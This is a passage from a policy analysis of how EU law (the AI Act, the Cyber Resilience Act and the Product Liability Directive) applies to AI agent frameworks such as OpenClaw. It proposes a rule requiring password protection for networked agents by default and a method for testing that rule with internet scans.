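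The hobbyist has almost no obligations, because the definition of a deployer in Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* excludes anyone who uses an AI system for a personal, non-professional activity. She bears the loss herself if the agent deletes her photos.

The bank has the most to do. Annex III covers systems that assess whether a person is creditworthy, but McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* notes an exception for systems that detect fraud. The bank could therefore run the same loop to look for stolen cards without coming under this entry. For the loan agent, the bank is both provider and deployer, because it built the agent and uses it.

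Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) lists the main duties. As provider, the bank has to assess and reduce the agent's risks, write detailed technical documentation, declare that the agent meets the legal requirements and register it in an EU database. As deployer, it has to tell applicants about the AI and assign competent people to oversee it.

The bank could still have these duties if it bought an agent. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, makes an organisation the provider if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. If loan officers started using an ordinary AI office assistant to process applications, the bank could take on all of a provider's duties even though it wrote none of the software.

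The start-up is a provider too, but its main duties concern transparency. Under Article 50 of the Act, an assistant that deals directly with people must make clear that it is AI. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* explains that, under guidelines from July 2026, an agent acting autonomously must also disclose whom it is acting for and repeat the disclosure at key steps. Greenberg Traurig, writing about an earlier draft of the guidelines, adds that the agent must also identify itself as AI to outsiders it deals with, such as a dentist's receptionist who receives its appointment request.

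The start-up must also put a machine-readable mark on most of the text its assistant generates. Source code needs no such mark, so this duty mostly doesn't apply to a coding agent like the one at the online shop. Breaking the transparency rules can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

If one of the start-up's business customers used the assistant to rank job applicants, that customer would become the provider of a high-risk system. The start-up would then have to hand over technical documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing. It would have none of these duties if it had clearly specified that nobody may turn the assistant into a high-risk system.

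### Which duties apply in December 2026

Many of these duties have not taken effect yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. National Law Review reports that the rules for uses such as credit assessment will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028.

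So in December 2026 the bank's loan agent is not subject to any of the Act's high-risk duties, even though credit scoring is one of the Commission's standard examples of high-risk AI. The bank must still follow older laws. DLA Piper (2026) points out that strict banking rules already govern such models, and EU data protection law covers the applicants' records.

The transparency rules, however, have applied since 2 August 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates* reports that most of the authorities' enforcement powers began the same day, and that systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, the guidelines on these rules become applicable only after formal adoption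 in all the EU's languages, but the duties they explain apply regardless.

Eight AI practices have been banned since February 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists a ninth ban, from December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The omnibus also weakened a general duty on providers and deployers, who must now take measures to help their staff learn about AI but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

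| Setting | Role under the Act | Main duties in December 2026 | Added from 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist's laptop | Usually none | None as a deployer | None |
| Bank's loan decisions | Provider and deployer | Avoid banned practices, support staff learning, follow banking and data protection law | Risk assessment, documentation, registration, human oversight, notice to applicants |
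| Hosted assistant | Provider | Avoid banned practices, support staff learning, disclose that it is an AI, mark its output | The high-risk duties too, unless the start-up consistently excludes high-risk uses |

### The exception for open-source tools

A bank that builds an agent from other people's parts needs to know how those parts behave. Article 25(4) therefore requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply.

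The requirement does not apply to people who publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence. This exemption covers many of the best-known frameworks, including OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. A bank that built its loan agent on the proprietary Claude Code would need an agreement with Anthropic, but if it used OpenClaw instead, the maintainers would not have to sign an agreement or help the bank.

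The exception does not cover general-purpose models, so a company that publishes a model's weights would still need an agreement with the bank. It is hard to see how that would work when the bank simply downloaded the model from a company on another continent.

The European Commission's *Recital 89*, part of the Act's official reasoning, encourages open-source developers to document their tools but does not oblige them to help the companies that use them. This exception makes sense for a student who publishes a hundred-line loop and could not negotiate with every bank that copies it. It is harder to defend for OpenClaw, which has a foundation and large companies behind it. The exception depends on the licence, regardless of the size of the organisation behind the tool. A bank that uses the tool has to find out for itself whether an update has changed a default, as happened when OpenClaw stopped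 requiring approval before running commands.

A maintainer who publishes a complete agent could still be a provider. The Act separately exempts open-source AI systems, but not if they are high-risk or come under the bans or the transparency rules. It is unclear whether OpenClaw is a complete agent or only a component. A harness can't infer anything without a model, which suggests that it is a component. But once users connect a model, it becomes the personal assistant that the maintainers advertise.

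If OpenClaw counts as a system, it could be high-risk under the European Commission's draft, because people can use a general assistant for almost anything. The maintainers would then have to either consistently exclude high-risk uses in everything they publish or take on a provider's duties from December 2027. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

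### What the operator doesn't know

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps in knowledge between the parties. The model's developer knows the model best but cannot foresee every risk of connecting it to particular tools. The company that builds the agent depends on the developer for information about the model's weaknesses. The deployer knows the customers and the data but may not understand the model or the harness.

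They think the omnibus only partly solves this with its new duty to share documentation and test access. They worry most that tool suppliers often count as neither model providers nor system providers, so the Act relies mainly on contracts to make them cooperate. For open-source tools, Article 25(4) removes even the duty to have a contract.

These gaps make an agent hard to predict, but they matter less for limiting what it can do. The bank can give the agent a read-only account, or block it from sending email, without understanding the model.

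A more serious weakness is that the Act's strictness depends mainly on an agent's purpose, and much less on its data and permissions, even though all three together make the deployment an attractive control point. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that giving an agent new tools can make it riskier without increasing the operator's duties. The online shop's agent could have permission to delete every customer record and still not count as high-risk, because repairing a shop's code is not on the list in Annex III.

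Nannini and colleagues would have providers look at all three. They say a provider's first task is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The inventory for the hundred-line loop would alarm the bank, because the loop can use the shell to do anything its account allows, from opening an application to emailing it to a stranger. To get an inventory it could defend, the bank would have to replace the shell with a few narrow tools, such as one that fetches an applicant's file and one that records a recommendation. A duty on the bank would therefore change the harness, even though the law doesn't mention harnesses.

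Nannini and colleagues' most far-reaching conclusion is that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the EU AI Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts, or changes during use, in ways nobody can trace. If the loan agent saved notes on past applications and consulted them later, it might treat its thousandth applicant more harshly than its first, even though nobody had changed its code. The Act distinguishes between adaptation that the provider planned for and a "substantial modification" of the system, and drift makes it hard to tell which has happened.

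That is a serious obstacle for agents with long-term memory, but a smaller one for a loop that starts every job with an empty log. Even if its agent had a memory, the bank could keep dated copies of the notes, stay on one version of the model, and regularly rerun old applications to check whether the recommendations had changed. The conclusion also dates from April 2026, before the omnibus gave providers until December 2027 to work out a solution.

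In the same paper, they complained that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents. The Commission has since covered agents in its transparency guidelines and its draft on high-risk systems, but still calls its thinking about them preliminary.

### A rule for the workplace

A government or an employer can also restrict where agents are used. In March 2026, Chinese agencies warned against using OpenClaw on office devices. This kind of rule is much cruder than the AI Act because it applies whether the agent formats slides or reads personnel files. But nobody has to classify the agent or assess its risks, and the employer responsible for compliance owns the computers and can check what is on them.

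A rule that names OpenClaw would not cover a renamed fork or the hundred-line loop. A ban on connecting office files to any unapproved agent would cover all three, and the employer could enforce it by limiting what staff can install and which outside addresses office computers can reach. Someone could still copy a file to a personal laptop and run an agent there, but they would be knowingly breaking a rule and risking their job to save some time on a report.

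### When holding the operator responsible fails

Premise 4 depends on every deployment having an operator the law can find and influence. The bank and the start-up are such operators, but the AI Act exempts personal use, so it imposes almost no duties on people who run OpenClaw at home for themselves. Adding duties would achieve little, because no authority could inspect so many private laptops. The Act still covers some of their conduct. According to heise online's *AI Transparency*, the draft transparency guidelines would require a label on privately made AI content if it is shared on social media and could influence political opinion.

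Self-hosting does not free a business from the Act, since a bank that runs an open-weight model on its own servers still decides on loans. But it does remove a source of evidence, because the provider of a rented model has records that an investigator might request. A small firm that runs everything itself and keeps no log could use an agent to sort job applications for years without any authority finding out. Hu and Rong's agents, which run on hardware that no single party controls, may not even have a firm operating them.

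The Act formally applies to providers anywhere in the world who place systems on the EU market, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, and to systems whose output people use in the EU. A foreign company with European customers has good reason to comply, but a fraudster abroad does not. Gardhouse and colleagues note that authorities can in some cases ask internet companies to restrict access to a service. That could keep a foreign version of the start-up's assistant out of Europe, but it would not stop a program running on the fraudster's own computer.

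Even operators that regulators can easily reach may get little scrutiny. Under the omnibus, the AI Office generally supervises agents built by the same company or corporate group as the model. National authorities supervise most of the rest, including an assistant that runs on another company's model. In late 2025 the AI Office had about 125 staff for all its work, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, while METR employed around 30 to test mainly for one kind of risk. The Act also gives individuals no right to sue, so a rejected loan applicant would have to complain to an authority or rely on other laws.

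Holding an operator responsible afterwards works badly when the harm is larger than the operator could pay for. Suppose a firm with €2 million in assets runs an agent that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing €1 billion in damage. The expected harm is €1 million a year, but the firm can lose no more than its €2 million, so its own expected loss is only €2,000 a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for €50,000 a year would prevent far more expected harm than it cost, yet the firm would save money by going without it. A larger fine would not help, because the firm could not pay it.

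Duties that apply before an agent goes into use, like the bank's risk assessment, don't depend on what the operator could pay later. However, the Act imposes most of them only for purposes that lawmakers have already listed, and someone planning to break into a hospital's computers will not register the agent first. That kind of harm has to be prevented by someone other than the operator, such as the company that runs the model or the hospital that secures its own systems.

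## Writing a framework rule and checking that it works

OpenClaw's maintainers decide how it behaves when it is first installed, not the agent's operator or the company that runs its model. A law could require the maintainers to choose differently. How much good that law would do depends partly on decisions lawmakers must make before drafting it.

### From a harm to a duty

Lawmakers should start with one harm and describe it precisely enough to count its occurrences. "Unsafe agents" is too vague, but "a stranger on the internet takes control of someone's agent" and "an agent deletes files its user wanted to keep" are specific enough. These two harms call for different rules, because a password keeps the stranger out but doesn't stop the agent from deleting files.

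They then have to decide whom the rule should bind. The best candidate is someone who can easily prevent the harm and whom a regulator can contact. In the stranger's case that is the publisher, who decides whether the program accepts connections from other machines and whether it requires a password first. A company that offers a ready-made copy of the program makes the same decision for its customers. GitHub only stores the code, so it could remove OpenClaw but not change its settings.

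The definition of "framework" has to cover OpenClaw without covering every script a student publishes. A minimum number of lines of code would be a poor test because a hundred-line harness can do real damage, and a publisher could get a longer one under the minimum by moving code into a separate library. A minimum number of users seems fairer but would be hard to measure, because OpenClaw doesn't report who uses it and automated downloads can inflate public counts.

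A rule usually works better if it defines the software by the feature that makes the harm possible. A stranger can take over an agent only if it accepts instructions over a network. The nineteen-line loop doesn't, so a rule based on that feature would not cover a student who published it. This approach works less well for accidental deletions, because the feature that makes them possible is shell access, which the loop has. A rule against deletions would have to exempt students another way, for instance by covering only finished programs that an organisation supplies to the public.

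The rule should require a result that an inspector can check by installing the program. If it only requires "adequate security", the publisher and the inspector will have to argue about what is adequate, while a rule that requires a particular method can soon go out of date. If the law had required every coding agent to ask before running each command, Anthropic could not have replaced most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a classifier until lawmakers changed the law.

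The rule also has to specify how it applies to forks. Someone who changes a copy for their own use mainly affects themselves, and an inspector is unlikely to see it. An organisation that publishes a changed version makes choices for other people, just as the original publisher does. If the rule requires a particular result, the stricter versions of OpenClaw from Kilo and NVIDIA should comply with little extra work.

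Finally, lawmakers should choose a measure of success and start tracking it before the rule takes effect. The published counts of exposed OpenClaw copies aren't comparable, so a law passed in spring 2026 would have had no reliable baseline.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU already has a law on software defaults, although it doesn't single out agents. *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Cyber Resilience Act, covers hardware and software supplied commercially on the EU market. A free program can still be commercial, for example if its publisher uses it to sell other services. The Act very probably covers Claude Code, which Anthropic supplies as part of its paid business.

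A company that markets such a product under its own name is its manufacturer. It has to assess the product's security risks and meet any applicable requirements, such as a secure default configuration, protection against unauthorised access and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. It must deal with new vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use the product if that is shorter. It also has to check open-source components with due care and share any security fix it writes for them with their maintainers. A company that sold an agent built on OpenClaw would therefore have to send OpenClaw's maintainers any security fix it wrote for the framework.

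When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and fuller details within 72 hours. It must then send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer's duties don't cover open-source software that its publisher doesn't monetise. Funding from companies does not by itself make a project commercial, and people who only contribute code to someone else's project have no duties. But the Act creates a separate role, the open-source software steward, for organisations that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Rybczynska (2025) explains in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* that stewards can be foundations, non-profits or companies, and that the role raises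 many questions because no earlier law had defined it.

The OpenClaw Foundation looks like a steward, provided it spends any surplus on non-profit aims. A steward must adopt a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in development. These duties go beyond what the AI Act's Article 25(4) requires of open-source tool makers, but they do not include shipping secure defaults.

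Authorities also cannot fine a steward. The original text seemed to let them fine stewards for late reports, but a correction in July 2025 ruled this out (ComplexDiscovery, *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform*, 2026).

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules on the bodies that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers' duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
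| 11 December 2027 | Everything else, including secure defaults and the stewards' duties |

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, confirms in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that its reporting platform opened on 11 September 2026 and that stewards need not report until December 2027. ComplexDiscovery reads the Act as also postponing fines until then, though no authority has confirmed this. So in December 2026 a manufacturer has to report an exploited flaw, but the Act does not yet require anyone to ship a secure default.

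Most duties will apply to products already on the market before December 2027 only after a "substantial modification". Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), summarizing the European Commission's July guidance, notes that such a change can trigger compliance duties. A security fix normally doesn't count, and the Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) welcomes the guidance for making routine fixes less likely to create heavy burdens.

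An update that raises the security risk can count as a substantial modification. A manufacturer that turned off approval prompts by default, as OpenClaw's maintainers did, might well have to show again that its product complied. Someone who substantially modifies a product and supplies the result commercially also takes on a manufacturer's duties, but a hobbyist who posts a fork without monetising it does not.

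The Act does little about malicious plug-ins. Merely hosting software on an open repository does not make a company a distributor, so GitHub, and probably ClawHub, would have no duty under the Act to check what people upload. EU countries can't add their own security requirements for selling products in areas the Act covers, but they can set stricter ones for products they buy or use.

### Product liability and free software

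The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies after a defective product has caused damage, and makes the manufacturer pay even if it was not at fault. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for EU countries to put the directive into national law.

The directive's text on Lexaris treats software as a product, whether it runs on the user's machine or online, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. "Mere source code" counts as information, not a product. According to the IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* (2024), the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied non-commercially, though supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial.

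The OpenClaw Foundation would therefore probably not have to pay under the directive if an agent deleted the hobbyist's photos. According to the legal site Cyber Laws, liability applies when somebody builds free software into a commercial product. The hobbyist might then have a claim against the company that sold the product, because lost data counts as damage. The online shop could not claim for its deleted orders under the directive, which excludes data used professionally.

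A manufacturer can also become liable if it stops supplying security updates and the lack of updates causes damage. That gives commercial publishers a reason to maintain their frameworks even when no one is inspecting them, but it does much less for users of free frameworks.

### Comparing five possible rules

| Rule | Who complies | How people could avoid it | Cost to volunteer maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
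| Secure defaults | Publishers of finished programs | Change the setting, install a fork or write their own loop | Usually some work once, then complaints from users |
| Vulnerability handling | Publishers | Dismiss valid reports, or stop publishing | High, and it never ends |
| Checks by plug-in stores | Whoever runs the store | Install plug-ins from elsewhere, or hide harmful instructions from the scanner | None without a store, high with one |
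| Procurement conditions | Organisations that buy or install agents | Use private accounts at work, or grant exceptions | Requests for paperwork, which they can refuse |
| Disclosure of the harness in test results | Anyone who publishes results | Publish nothing, or test with a specially tuned harness | Almost none |

A rule on vulnerability handling could do the most harm to volunteers. Between January and April, OpenClaw received almost twelve security reports a day. At twenty minutes each, reading them would take about four hours a day, before any fixes. Companies lend OpenClaw staff, but a volunteer with a day job would probably give up. For small projects, a law could require only a contact address for reports and a clear notice when nobody maintains the program.

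The cheapest useful check for a plug-in store is a limit on how much a new account can upload, which would have slowed the attackers on ClawHub. Liu proposes treating plug-ins like any other part of the software supply chain, with a record of where each came from, checks that nobody has altered it and, where feasible, a digital signature. Under this proposal, organisations with sensitive data would use only approved stores. These measures protect people better but cost the store more, so they suit a store with paid staff.

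A public body can set procurement conditions without a new law on publishers, because it can refuse to buy an agent that fails them. Liu wants buyers to ask whether they can read the agent's records, interrupt and resume it safely, and replace its model provider. A buyer might then choose an agent with a slightly lower benchmark score. But the benefits may not reach anyone else, as with OpenClaw's separate enterprise version.

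A disclosure rule would require anyone who publishes an agent's score to report the harness and its version, the settings, the limits on steps and tokens, and the number of runs. Since the harness can change a score by about ten points, this would help buyers and safety testers a good deal. It wouldn't protect anyone who had already installed a badly configured agent.

A secure default is the best of the five options for protecting against strangers on the internet. It puts little burden on the publisher, and it protects people who never read about security.

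### Proposals to govern the harness itself

Liu proposes a broader change, in which institutions would approve the model, the harness configuration and the application separately. When an institution approves a model or a whole AI system, it may also be approving the harness around the model without having looked at it. Liu's report does not represent the United Nations University's official position.

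Liu's example is an agent that sorts case reports for a humanitarian agency. Its harness can read approved sources and write only to a structured case file, with no general internet access. Two people must agree before the agent does anything that affects a beneficiary's status. If someone later gave the agent access to email, the agency would have to approve the harness again, even though the model would be the same.

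Separate approval also saves work. An agency with three models, five harness configurations and ten applications would need 18 approvals instead of the 150 needed to approve every combination. But some models do much better in one harness than in another, so a model and harness that were approved separately could still work badly together. Liu therefore recommends testing each model with its harness, which would mean at most 15 more tests in this example.

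That is manageable for an agency that decides when to update, but it would be much harder for a regulator that had to approve every release of OpenClaw for all users. Liu's proposal therefore makes more sense as a procedure for institutions and their suppliers than as a licence to publish. Liu would also require less of low-risk agents, such as those that only read internal documents.

Hacker and Holweg call for "a fundamental shift in oversight toward the orchestration layer", the software that coordinates agents. They consider a new legal category for general-purpose agents that many companies build on. The makers of these agents would have duties similar to those of model providers.

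They find several arguments for it. Fixing a risk once, at the source, is cheaper than fixing it in every product built on the agent. The harness can also add risks that model rules don't cover, especially when the model is too small to come under those rules. One of their examples, a coding agent that installs security updates on laptops around the world, could do enormous damage without fitting any of the AI Act's high-risk categories.

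Against this, Hacker and Holweg argue that most of the risk comes from the model, that another layer of duties would burden small companies, and that the Cyber Resilience Act and liability law already cover part of the problem. They conclude there is "no major urgency" for reform. Their proposals for the AI Act include a minimum schedule for human oversight of high-risk agents and a right to information from model providers. These would bind operators and model providers, not framework publishers, so the paper supports a framework rule less strongly than its abstract suggests.

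According to *Beyond Task Success* (2026), orchestration software can enforce only requirements that it can check using the information available while the agent is running. For example, a harness can block a payment that nobody approved, but it may be unable to determine whether a bank had a lawful reason to collect an applicant's records.

Standards bodies could also set defaults. The Agentic AI Foundation oversees the Model Context Protocol, a harness called goose, and AGENTS.md, a common format for files that give agents instructions about a project. Liu suggests that UN organisations work with the foundation instead of repeating its work. The foundation could probably agree on a shared security default faster than a legislature could. But its founders include companies that sell agents, and a publisher that disliked the standard could ignore it.

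The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for public comments on AI agents in January 2026. Nannini and colleagues report that one of the six priority areas was identity management, which covers how agents prove who they are and what they may access. Comments closed on 9 March. The request is not binding, but a later law or contract could refer to any standard that results from it.

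### A rule on network access

The rule below addresses the risk of a stranger taking control of an agent over the internet. Its numbers are suggestions, and a legislature would need to fit the wording to its own law.

1. This rule covers any finished program that lets a language model run commands or use other services, and that can take instructions from another machine.
2. An organisation that publishes such a program under its own name must make it refuse instructions from other machines by default, unless the sender provides a password or key unique to that installation. This applies to every installation method the organisation supplies.
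3. Users may turn this protection off, but only through a separate setting and after a warning that anyone who can reach the program will be able to control it.
4. Updates must not turn the protection off. They must turn it on for users who have not chosen otherwise.
5. An organisation that publishes a modified version has the same duties for that version. People who modify a copy for their own use have none.
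6. An individual who publishes such a program has these duties only from 30 days after the regulator notifies them that it has found 1,000 unprotected copies.
7. The rule does not cover source code that people publish for study, or companies that only host code.
8. The regulator must first order a publisher to correct a breach. It may fine a commercial publisher that ignores the order, but not a volunteer or a non-profit organisation.
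9. The rule takes effect six months after adoption and expires three years later, unless the regulator shows that it has passed a test published in advance.

Clause 2 covers every installation method because OpenClaw's Docker file was less safe than its ordinary installation. Each copy needs its own password because attackers would quickly learn a shared one. To check compliance, an inspector would install the program in each way the publisher offers, connect from a second computer without a password and try to give the agent an instruction.

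Clause 6 spares students and hobbyists, but a 30-day notice would have come far too late for OpenClaw, which was still largely one person's project when its exposed copies multiplied within a week in January 2026. Binding individuals from the first day would fix this, but it would also cover a student who posted a small networked agent for a few friends.

The rule would not change OpenClaw much at first, because recent versions already require a token or password to start on an open network. It would stop the maintainers from weakening that default later, as they did with approval prompts, and it would also apply to rival frameworks. It would not have prevented the one-click attack on OpenClaw, in which the attacker stole a valid token. In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act will require something similar of manufacturers from December 2027, so the rule would mainly extend the requirement to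 non-profit publishers such as the OpenClaw Foundation.

### Testing the rule with internet scans

An internet scan contacts a very large number of addresses and records which programs answer. To check this rule, it has to count the agents that don't ask for a password, rather than all the agents it can reach, because the rule lets people put an agent on the network as long as it asks for one. The scan can often tell from a program's first reply whether it asks for a password, and it should never give somebody else's agent an instruction.

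One team should run the same scan every week, from three months before the rule takes effect until a year afterwards. The scan should look for OpenClaw, its rivals and its forks. For comparison, it should also look for some similar programs that the rule doesn't cover, such as software for running a home photo library. Comparing countries would be less useful, since publishers usually ship the same default everywhere.

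With invented figures, the result might look like this:

| | Before the rule | A year after |
|---|---|---|
| Agents the scan can reach | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Unprotected agents | 6,000 (15%) | 3,000 (5%) |
| Unprotected share of the comparison programs | 10% | 8% |

The unprotected share fell by two percentage points among the comparison programs, which the rule did not affect. If agents had followed the same trend, their share would have fallen from 15% to 13%, leaving 7,800 of the 60,000 unprotected. The scan found 3,000, so on that assumption the rule prevented about 4,800 unprotected copies. Subtracting 3,000 from 6,000 would understate the effect, because the number of agents grew.

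The team could also compare releases. If 14% of copies running the last release before the change are unprotected, compared with 4% of copies running the next release, the new default is a likely cause of the drop. But people who update promptly may be more careful, so the team should check whether earlier releases showed similar drops.

News coverage could confound the result. Lawmakers often act after a scandal, and coverage of the scandal may also lead users to add passwords. If the coverage is only about agents, the comparison programs won't show its effect, and the rule will appear to have caused the added passwords.

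Changes in what the scanner can recognise can also distort the results. A new login page might hide the program's name, so that protected copies disappear from the count. The unprotected share would then rise even if the rule was working, so the team should report the number of unprotected copies as well as the share. One copy may also appear at several addresses over time, and some agents that look unprotected will be decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers.

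Actual takeovers would be a better measure than missing passwords, but they are hard to count. Manufacturers' reports under the Cyber Resilience Act might help the authorities, but ComplexDiscovery notes that these reports do not go into a public register. ENISA will publish a trend report only every two years.

Before the rule takes effect, the regulator should state what would count as failure. It could reasonably say that the rule fails unless the number of unprotected copies, across all frameworks and forks, is at least 50% below what the comparison predicts. In the example it is 62% below, so the rule passes. If OpenClaw's number fell but its rivals' rose by the same amount, the rule would fail.

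The rule would also fail if more than a tenth of the reachable copies running new releases were unprotected. That would mean either that publishers were ignoring the rule or that many users were turning the protection off, and the inspector's installation test would show which.

The first scans might also find hardly any unprotected agents. This is a real possibility for OpenClaw, since most of the exposed copies Censys found in January already required a token. If so, lawmakers should drop the rule and look for a more common harm.

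### Whether the rule would push people to unmaintained forks

Critics of framework rules can object that safeguards annoy people, who then move to a fork that has neither the safeguards nor the latest security fixes. Some users would end up worse off than if there had been no rule. The estimate of harm avoided can be turned around to show how bad the forks would have to be before the rule did more harm than good:

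harm after the rule = share staying × (1 − reduction) + share leaving × m

Suppose a rule halves harm among users who stay with a framework, but a tenth of users switch to forks. If total harm before the rule is 1, and those who switch now suffer or cause m times as much harm as before, then harm after the rule is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × m. This reaches 1, cancelling the benefit, only if the forks are 5.5 times as dangerous as the original. If 40% of users switched, m would only have to reach 1.75, which is quite plausible for software that nobody patches.

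The objection therefore depends mainly on how many people leave, and a password should drive away very few. Most users would enter it once on each device. Anyone who disliked it could turn it off under clause 3 and still receive security fixes. If the rule allowed no off switch, moving to a fork would be the easiest way to avoid the password. A new fork would also start with the password on, because it copies the original code, so its owner would have to remove it deliberately.

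Compulsory approval prompts are more vulnerable to this objection because many users already find them irritating enough to turn off. Any rule that demands so much work that volunteers abandon their projects is also more vulnerable, because the original software would then be unmaintained too.

The team can use the same scans to check whether the objection is right. It should record which version each copy runs and count the copies whose publisher has released no security fix for 90 days. If that number grows much faster after the rule takes effect, and most of the growth is in forks, the rule is probably driving people to them. The regulator should then relax or withdraw the rule, even if the number of agents without a password has fallen.
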